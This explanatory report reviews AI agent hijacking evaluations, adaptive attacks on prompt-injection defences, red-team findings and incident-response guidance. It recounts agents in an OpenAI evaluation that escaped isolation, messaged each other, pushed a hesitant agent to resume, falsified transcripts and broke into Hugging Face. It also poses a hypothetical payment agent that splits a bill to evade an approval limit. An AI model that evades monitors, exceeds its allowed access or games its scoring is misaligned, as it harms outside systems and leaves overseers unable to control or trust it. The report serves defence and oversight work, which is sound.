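*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the NIST centre CAISI, reports a January 2025 test that compared existing attacks with new ones. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

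The 81% figure is not an estimate for today's models. Both figures come from the same model, so the difference between them is entirely due to the attackers. A vendor that quoted only the 11% would have misled readers, because that figure reflects the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the product.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations found the same pattern across twelve published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

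| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
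| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, by contrast, had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

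Unlike a fraudster with an invoice, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when they attacked a detector, could see how confident it was that their text was hostile. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors worth having because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. An owner can therefore use a detector to reduce the number of attacks that reach the agent, but should not grant the agent extra permissions because of it.

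### Low success rates and repeated attempts

Public contests produce much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the contest that NIST summarised. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave any sign of that action out of its final answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

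The rates are low partly because they count every attempt, including failed experiments. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, the weakest model. However, participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often would not have.

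Even the lowest rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying, as with the hundred hostile invoices. Turned round, the formula used there gives the number of attempts needed for a probability c of at least one success, if each attempt has the same chance p and does not depend on the others:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt succeeds 8.5% of the time, an attacker needs 8 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.5%, the attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance and 598 for a 95% chance, but sending 598 emails costs almost nothing.

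The assumption of independence is only a rough approximation, as CAISI's test shows. Its testers tried attacks with five malicious goals, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each, the average success rate had risen to 80%, whereas applying the formula to the 57% average gives virtually 100%. The actual rate was probably lower because the five goals differed greatly in difficulty, and repeating an attack does little if the agent almost never falls for it.

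The contest results support this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have seen at least one success. Only 13 did. Some actions were therefore much safer than the average suggests, and others were less safe. To learn the risk of a particular action, such as a change of bank details, an owner has to test that action.

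Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from their failures and share what works. This can help them deceive even a more resistant model, but a design rule still limits what the deceived agent can do. If the agent has no permission to edit supplier records, it can't change one even if the 598th email deceives it.

### Figures for models of 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI, which makes one of the models, used its own harness to run AgentDojo's tasks with one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, for 949 attacked episodes per model. It then repeated the test after adding a short policy to the developer's instructions that told the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows six of the models.

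| Model | Attack success | Attack success with the policy | Tasks completed when not under attack, without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

In this test, a few sentences of instructions seem to have nearly solved the problem, and Beam completed only one percentage point fewer tasks with the policy than without it. But the attack was a single fixed message that did not change with the model or the policy, a limit Reflection AI itself states. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also work through the text of the prompt, and they too looked excellent until someone adapted the attack.

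Even for the attack that Reflection AI used, a model with no successful attacks in 949 independent episodes could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Results also vary with the setting. Meta's Muse Glimmer model followed the injection in 3% of these episodes but in 17% of episodes in a second test with different tasks.

An agent can also seem more resistant to attacks than it is if it gets little done. Attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2% of the time in the first test, but the model completed just 61% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Reflection AI warns that the attack success rate is low partly because the model failed to act.

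An owner can use such a table to rule out a model that a well-known attack defeats 40% of the time. A score of zero is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the next attacker can write a new attack.

### What NVIDIA's testers found in company agents

Benchmarks test the model under controlled conditions. NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking agents in use or development, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in 2026, reports four faults that recurred whenever an agent proved exploitable:

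- **No restriction on who could use the agent.** Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
- **Tools that could run arbitrary code.** Even routine development commands, such as installing a package, can run an attacker's code. A second model that reviews commands tends to approve them because they look normal.
- **Unrestricted outgoing connections.** These let the testers take data out and connect directly to the machine where the agent was running.
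- **Passwords and keys that the agent could read.** The testers found them in configuration files, command histories and the settings of the running program.

The most common safeguard NVIDIA's team found was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The team regularly defeated both by making harmful requests look like legitimate work. NVIDIA recommends enforcing limits outside the model by restricting each agent to named users, isolating any code it runs, blocking outgoing connections except to listed addresses, and keeping long-lived credentials in a separate program that the agent cannot read.

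The team does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so its findings cannot show how common the faults are. Blocking outgoing connections made the testers slower and their attacks less reliable, but it did not protect passwords that the agent could read, because the testers got the agent to reveal them in the chat. When an agent answers strangers, the conversation is a form of outside communication, so an owner who checks the agent against the lethal trifecta has to count it along with images, links and any other output that leaves the company.

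### Lost usefulness and tired approvers

These limits do little to reduce an agent's usefulness when its work follows a known procedure. The payment agent does not need to edit supplier records, because staff can make the few genuine changes each year. A research assistant, another of Meta's examples, can still do most of its research in a browser without the user's saved logins.

These rules restrict a general assistant much more, because its appeal is that it reads whatever arrives and acts on it. The Rule of Two requires supervision for such an assistant, and CaMeL prevents it from planning a task that depends on instructions in an email. Owners who want one are likely to let it keep all three of Meta's properties and rely on a person to approve its actions.

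The person who approves the agent's actions can easily become the weakest part of the design. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings among the ways a compliant agent can fail, but does not estimate how often this happens. Suppose a finance manager is asked to approve 60 payments a week, and one payment a year is fraudulent. A manager who approved every payment without reading it would be right 3,119 times out of 3,120, and would have little reason to start reading before the one mistake.

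Vendors are also under pressure to ask users for approval less often. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which asks for fewer approvals, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several paid plans. This may be better than prompts that nobody reads, but it moves the decision from a person back to software. The remaining protection depends on whether that software applies fixed rules or relies on another model that an attacker can deceive.

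Approval works better when the agent asks for it rarely and only at the step an attacker would need. The furniture maker could let the agent pay matched invoices to accounts it has paid before, up to a weekly total, and stop for approval only when an account number is new. That might produce two or three requests a month, few enough for the manager to phone the supplier each time. The company would keep most of the labour savings, and a fraudster would have to deceive a person with a specific reason to be suspicious.

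## The Hugging Face breach and the US practices for agents that exceed their instructions

Design rules limit what an agent can do after an attacker deceives it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No attacker had deceived the agents, and no person had told them to break in. Three months later, US agencies published practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions.

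### How a security test became a real attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some tasks were impossible because the intended vulnerability did not allow a break-in. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

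OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents shared an internal service. They used it to leave each other messages and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gives no number, but the company said METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

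Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring software would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions as a motive, but agrees that their reasoning about the scorer kept the attack going. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the transcript check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

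Some agents recorded doubts. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one resumed. Others refused to take part or objected to particular tactics.

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored material in an account on another company's service after finding the account's leaked credentials online. They gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

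The outside investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", so their counts are best read as estimates.

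### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

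On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the shared service. OpenAI's responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

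Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, as a customer worried about its own data. It did not investigate its agents until 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, when it received an alert about unusual use of credentials. The two companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July and found that they matched. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach a day later.

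### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also isolated its test environments more tightly and restricted their outgoing connections. OpenAI already had software that flagged suspicious plans in models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. In its largest change, it now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.

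OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI is assessing its own monitoring in hindsight, and it had improved the monitors used in its review after learning what to look for. Agents that plan differently, or write less about their plans, may be harder to catch.

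After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product. A safer harness might therefore have concealed the weaknesses of the model in the July tests. A company that rents a model should not assume that the vendor's safety results still hold with its own harness.

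### The Medicare portal and late notification

Hugging Face detected its own breach, but other organisations had to wait for an AI company to tell them about theirs. The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says that agents reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

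The article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, it had six days after the notice to save the records from the day of the breach:

days left to save the evidence = days the logs are kept − days until notification

According to the same article, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted by then.

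### The ten practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides the practices into five stages. The table matches them to OpenAI's timeline, with details of the later stages from National Law Review.

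| Stage | Practice | Main measures | When it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical security controls | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, a list of permitted network destinations | Before the training runs in May |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity criteria, drills, outside auditors, approval of the risk by senior leaders | 27 June, when staff let the test continue, and 7 July, when tests resumed |
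| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Observation of the model, harness, host computer and network; decoys that reveal an escape | From May onwards |
| Detect | 4. Protection of the monitors | Logs that agents cannot reach; practice attacks on the monitors | 8 to 13 July, when agents tried to alter their transcripts |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Saved models, logs and rejected tool calls; human checks of key facts | 5 July, and again from 19 July |
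| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Automatic stops, a pause for similar agents, revoked credentials | 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Checks before a restart | Working monitors and shutdown mechanisms; a replay of the incident | 5 to 7 July |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notices to everyone whose systems the agents compromised, with timelines and transcripts | From 20 July |
| Report | 9. Government | Any reports the law requires, then voluntary ones to centres at NIST and the NSA | From 20 July |
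| Report | 10. The public | Public details where appropriate, as early as feasible | From 21 July |

The practices closely match what happened in July, which is not surprising because the agencies wrote them after a summer of such incidents. Some of the measures would have helped much less than others.

**Prepare.** The agencies advise organisations to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. OpenAI already made agents install software through an internal service so that they would not contact outside sites directly, but the agents got out through that service. Single-use infrastructure would probably have helped more, because agents in separate tests would have had no lasting place to leave messages. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An engineer who took this seriously would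 assume that agents will attack the gateway itself.

Another measure is to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task. In OpenAI's later test, ChatGPT's instructions and harness together made a large difference, though OpenAI does not say how much of the difference came from the instructions. In July, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task but did it anyway.

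**Detect.** Monitoring the harness relies on its transcripts, and agents researched ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The fourth practice covers this danger and the risk that a model's output contains an attack on the monitor that reads it, which matters if the monitor is a language model.

**Respond.** An automatic shutdown on 27 June would not have required a decision from on-call staff. But ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a normally alarming network scan could look like part of the exercise, and a rule that shut down agents for scanning would halt many legitimate tests. A better trigger would have been contact between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, since no task in the test required it.

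The practices also call for a search for other agents that may be involved. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

**Recover.** The seventh practice recommends replaying an incident to check that the strengthened measures would catch it. In early July, such a replay could have given false reassurance. OpenAI had blocked the known routes, and after the rebuild the agents' first attempts to reach the internet failed, but they then found another route.

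The agencies' more useful recommendation is "training-safe recovery", which means fixing an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it. The agents that created the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI found that this training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and thinks this may have contributed to the later agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the shared service removed the old messages but did not change what the model had learned.

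**Report.** OpenAI told Hugging Face about its involvement on the day it discovered it. Reporting the message board earlier, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed, might have helped other companies. The ninth practice therefore invites voluntary reports of near-misses as well as incidents, with an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

### What counts as an "SI control incident"

The practices apply to an "SI control incident". SI here simply means AI, and "control" means keeping an agent within limits. NIST, NSA and CISA define such an incident by three conditions:

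- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are *uninstructed*, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, security controls or other measures that the operator imposed to define the task or keep people in charge. The policies can be explicit or implicit.

An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not harm anyone outside the organisation. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On 8 May, for example, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to break through to the internet to complete a spreadsheet. OpenAI could have recorded this as a near-miss, depending on how significant the attempt itself was.

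The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a *cybersecurity incident*, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident may involve no hacking, as when an agent makes a payment or moves machinery without authorisation.

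The agencies treat a hijacked agent's behaviour as instructed, whether the cause is prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. The invoice fraud against the furniture maker is therefore not a control incident, and the company would handle it as a cybersecurity incident or as fraud.

Messages between agents make this category harder to apply. The OpenAI agent that waited for "GO" was, in a sense, following an instruction, but it came from another of OpenAI's agents, which no person or outside attacker had directed. The sensible reading is to consider the agents together, as the phrase "one or more" allows. Otherwise an operator could exclude most of the July attack by pointing out that the agents had given each other orders. If an outsider had planted the "GO" message, it would have been an adversarial instruction, and that part of the attack would have had a different cause from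 the rest.

**An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task.** Suppose the furniture maker lets its agent make payments of up to €500 without approval. The finance manager asks it to pay the week's invoices, and it splits a €1,400 bill into three payments so that none needs her approval. She didn't ask it to do this, and it has evaded a limit meant to keep her involved, which is the kind of behaviour the definition is intended to cover.

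"Uninstructed" therefore has to refer to the action and not to the goal. OpenAI had told the agents to solve the tasks, so if an instruction to reach a goal authorised every means of reaching it, the attack on Hugging Face would also have been instructed. Including implicit policies also helps, because no owner can list every shortcut in advance.

It is less clear whether three small payments are "significant". The agencies ask organisations to set their own criteria for severity, and list severity scores as future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may report the split payments while another treats them as an ordinary error, so their incident counts will not be comparable.

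On Friday evening the furniture maker finds that its payment agent has changed a supplier's bank details, and nobody can yet explain why. The cause could be an injected instruction, a false entry in the agent's memory or a mistake. Whether this is a control incident depends on the cause, which the company may not know for weeks. Even if the company finds no hidden instruction, it can't rule one out, because the agent may have read it in a document that the company no longer has.

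Hugging Face was in a similar position on 16 July, when it could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not who, if anyone, had ordered the attack. It could still respond, because the definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on what happens to the victim's systems. An operator has a harder problem, because where it should look next depends on the cause. If the cause was an injection, the furniture maker needs to find the malicious document and every agent that has read it. If the agent acted without instructions, the company should pause other agents with the same model and harness, because they may do the same.

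While the cause is unknown, the company should do both. It should also stop the payment agent, revoke its credentials, ask the bank to hold the money, and save the agent's inputs and logs. None of these steps depends on the incident's category, so responders should not wait to settle it before acting. The category matters later, for choosing a lasting remedy or counting incidents by cause, as in NIST's earlier division of agent risks into hostile input, insecure models and harm without an attacker.

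### Deployers, victims and missing identity logs

TechRadar's article criticises the practices in the most detail. Its author is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that stands to gain if businesses spend more on detecting and investigating what agents do. The article says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own count is over 80, but the article does not list those cases.

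One objection is that the practices are written for the wrong audience. The organisations that suffered these incidents were not training or testing agents at the time, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA described the intended audience more narrowly, emphasising unreleased systems and agents with reduced safeguards.

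This is a fair point about deployers. The furniture maker could limit its agent's access and practise shutting it down, but it could not preserve the model's weights or monitor its full reasoning, because the vendor has both. Victims are better served than the article suggests. A company whose servers are broken into by an agent has suffered an intrusion, for which NIST already has general guidance, and the article itself recommends that victims report it as one. But victims lack information that only the operator has, which is why late notification is so damaging.

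The other objection is that the practices leave out the identity layer. They name only the model, the harness, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, even though a deployed agent acts through its credentials. *Identity logs* record which account or token did what in each system. The system that receives a request normally writes these logs, so they can also expose an agent that has falsified its own transcript.

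The July incident strongly supports this objection. The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents flagged unusual identity-related calls involving the roles of an internal service. The practices do call for least privilege and for revoking any credentials an agent has obtained. NIST's identity tenets, published eleven days later, also call for a separate identity and a tamper-evident record for each agent. But a security team that monitored only the four named layers could miss the kind of signal that exposed the agents in July.

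However, keeping more logs can mean storing personal data and trade secrets, since both can appear in prompts, reasoning and tool results. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new requests for evidence with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. The furniture maker could keep a year's record of which account its agent used and what the agent changed, but delete the full text of ordinary invoices much sooner. It would then have to save that text quickly if something went wrong.

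### NIST's plans for attacks and malfunctions

NIST intends to fill some of these gaps. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announces an internal report, IR 8621, on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The workshop took place before the Hugging Face breach, so its findings are not a response to the critics, but they address several of the same problems.

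ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted stronger management of the accounts and permissions that agents use. They noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services. To contain such an agent, responders should therefore revoke its access everywhere it can act. Participants also wanted records of a model's reasoning, because ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss an injected instruction. The furniture maker could see from identity logs that its agent edited a supplier's record, but not that the instruction came from a line in an invoice.

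The main planned change is to SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. Unlike the October practices, this guidance would not be limited to training and testing, so it could help a company that only uses agents.

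The invoice fraud would fall under Part A and the split payments under Part B. A responder who sees only a changed bank account on Friday evening, with no explanation, would not know which part to follow. NIST could solve this by giving both parts the same first steps and separating them only once the responder has evidence of the cause. It would also need to let responders change the category, since investigators may first suspect a malfunction and find the hidden text later.

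NIST has set no deadlines for this work, and Part B may never appear. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on logs and information sharing, and to set up a community in which organisations can compare incidents. Separately, one Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, and another would create a board to investigate major incidents, with no power to regulate.

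A company that uses agents can deal with part of the notification problem now. Workshop participants recommended contracts that require vendors to report incidents, preserve evidence and allow audits. The furniture maker could ask its vendor to report any incident affecting its systems within ten days, and keep its own identity logs for a year. Such contract terms would not help an organisation like Services Australia if it had no contract with the company whose agent reached its portal. Keeping logs for longer would protect it more dependably.

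## How well the frameworks work in practice

Longer logs and notification clauses are sensible precautions, but they may still fail to protect a company that adopts them. Researchers have tested the frameworks mainly by grading their texts. In surveys, companies have reported how they protect their AI applications and what has gone wrong, and a few well-documented incidents show where a particular measure would have stopped the damage.

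### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

The widest comparison of coverage is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty of Crew Scaler wrote in March 2026 in reply to NIST's request for information. They scored 16 frameworks on each of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A framework "covers" a threat if it scores at least 2. The table shows seven of the 16 frameworks.

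| Framework | What it is | Share of threats covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Risk list | 65.3% |
| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | Toolkit from the US defence department's AI office | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Threat model and defences from staff of Amazon Web Services | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Technique catalogue | 52.8% |
| ENISA's multilayer framework | Good practices from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
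| NIST's AI RMF | Guide to managing AI risks | 48.7% |
| DIU Responsible AI Guidelines | Ethics worksheets from a US defence innovation unit | 6.2% |

Most of the frameworks' coverage is indirect. OWASP's list ranks first for direct coverage, but it offers a direct mitigation for only 28 of the 193 threats (14.5%). ATLAS is second with 9.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to help find the threats, prompting a model with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. The model produced about 1,700 candidates, which an expert with an NVIDIA qualification in agentic AI initially reviewed for accuracy. Some of the threats are realistic, such as an approval screen labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a production database. Others are more speculative, such as an attacker who causes faults lasting four minutes because the alarm goes off only after five.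 Nguyen and colleagues caution that these are plausible attacks, not confirmed weaknesses in any product.

Every item counts equally, which distorts the totals. Only seven of the 193 items concern injection, while 34 concern data leakage. A framework that fully covered injection and nothing else would score 3.6%. ENISA's 2023 document has no guidance on prompt injection, according to Nguyen and colleagues, yet it covers half of the items and ranks above the AI RMF. That coverage would be little help to the furniture maker, whose payment agent followed an instruction in an invoice.

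The least covered category is non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. An agent may plan differently each time it receives the same task, so it can pass a test once and fail it later. Data leakage averages 1.340 and abuse of trust between agents 1.369. On five items, no framework scored above 1. Four of them concern planning algorithms or the use of computing resources, and the fifth is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all that no framework could easily address by name.

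According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, but this is inconsistent with the paper's own averages. Uncovered items score 1 and covered items score at most 3, so a framework that covers a share c of a category's items can average at most 1 + 2c there. OWASP's list averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it must cover at least (2.16 − 1) / 2, or 58%, of that category.

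### 136 concerns in three governance documents

An earlier audit, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), looked for faults in the documents themselves. Five researchers read three texts line by line: NIST's AI RMF, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded 136 "concerns", meaning recommendations or policies that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. One was that the ICO's toolkit suggests mapping where data flows but does not require it.

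The researchers agreed closely with one another, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the serious ones, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of the experts accepted.

The researchers rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. They used the ratings to calculate four measures:

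- The *Risk Severity Index* summarises how serious a document's concerns are overall.
- The *Root Cause Vulnerability Score* is the share of the total risk that comes from one cause, such as an ambiguous requirement or a process with missing steps.
- The *Attack Vector Potential Index* combines those shares with the number of concerns under each cause to estimate how exposed a system would be.
- The *Compliance-Security Gap Percentage* is the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high.

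The audit's best-known result, that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", uses the last of these:

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high) / (all concerns) × 100

This formula does not measure how many risks NIST addresses, because the researchers recorded only faults. A document with two concerns, both serious, would have a gap of 100%, while a much worse one with 80 concerns, 40 of them serious, would have a gap of 50%.

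The 69.23% figure also does not match the audit's own counts. The table of results lists 28 concerns for NIST, 17 of them high, or 61%. The discussion of ALTAI attributes those same 28 concerns to ALTAI, so the researchers may have swapped the two documents somewhere. If so, NIST would have 49 serious concerns out of 78, or 63%. The counts support nothing more precise than "about three in five."

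The researchers acknowledge that none of the three documents is mainly about security, and say their audit is aimed at companies that use them as if they were. This limits what the audit can show about NIST. A company that follows the AI RMF is supposed to choose its own protective measures and can take them from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Anyone who reads only the AI RMF will therefore find gaps that the catalogue fills.

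Older standards have similar faults. The audit's method comes from Stevens and colleagues, who in 2020 found 148 issues in three established digital security standards. The 136 issues the audit found are therefore weak evidence that AI frameworks are unusually bad, and may partly reflect how many faults a determined reader can find in any long standard.

Both projects depend on people's judgements of texts, and those judgements can change. In one project, the auditors first considered the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, then accepted the experts' point that a company can document the consultation. Even a perfect score would show only that the advice exists.

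### Surveys of incidents and protective measures

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 65% of survey respondents had experienced an incident related to AI agents in the previous 12 months. The respondents were 418 IT and security professionals, who answered online in January (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities, commissioned the survey. Token Security's *65 percent of enterprises have already experienced AI agent security incidents* describes the incidents more broadly, as involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow". Companies might differ on whether a scheduled script counts as an autonomous workflow.

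Among respondents with incidents, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disruption and 35% financial loss. This means about 40% of all respondents had an incident that exposed data and 23% had one that cost money.

Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance had published another survey, commissioned by Zenity, which helped to create the Agent Control Standard. In it, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions. The gap between 65% and 47% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since a random sample of 418 respondents would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The two surveys probably differed in whom they reached or in what they counted as an incident. Both sponsors also sell protection against such incidents.

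Respondents may not know the true answer. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had been running agents they had not known about. In March, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. A company in that position could overlook an agent's mistake, or blame an agent for something an employee did.

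Official figures are less dramatic. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers businesses, charities and educational institutions, with fieldwork from August to December 2025. According to NCC Group's *News reaction UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind in the past 12 months. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for business owners, puts the share at 65% for medium-sized businesses and 69% for large ones.

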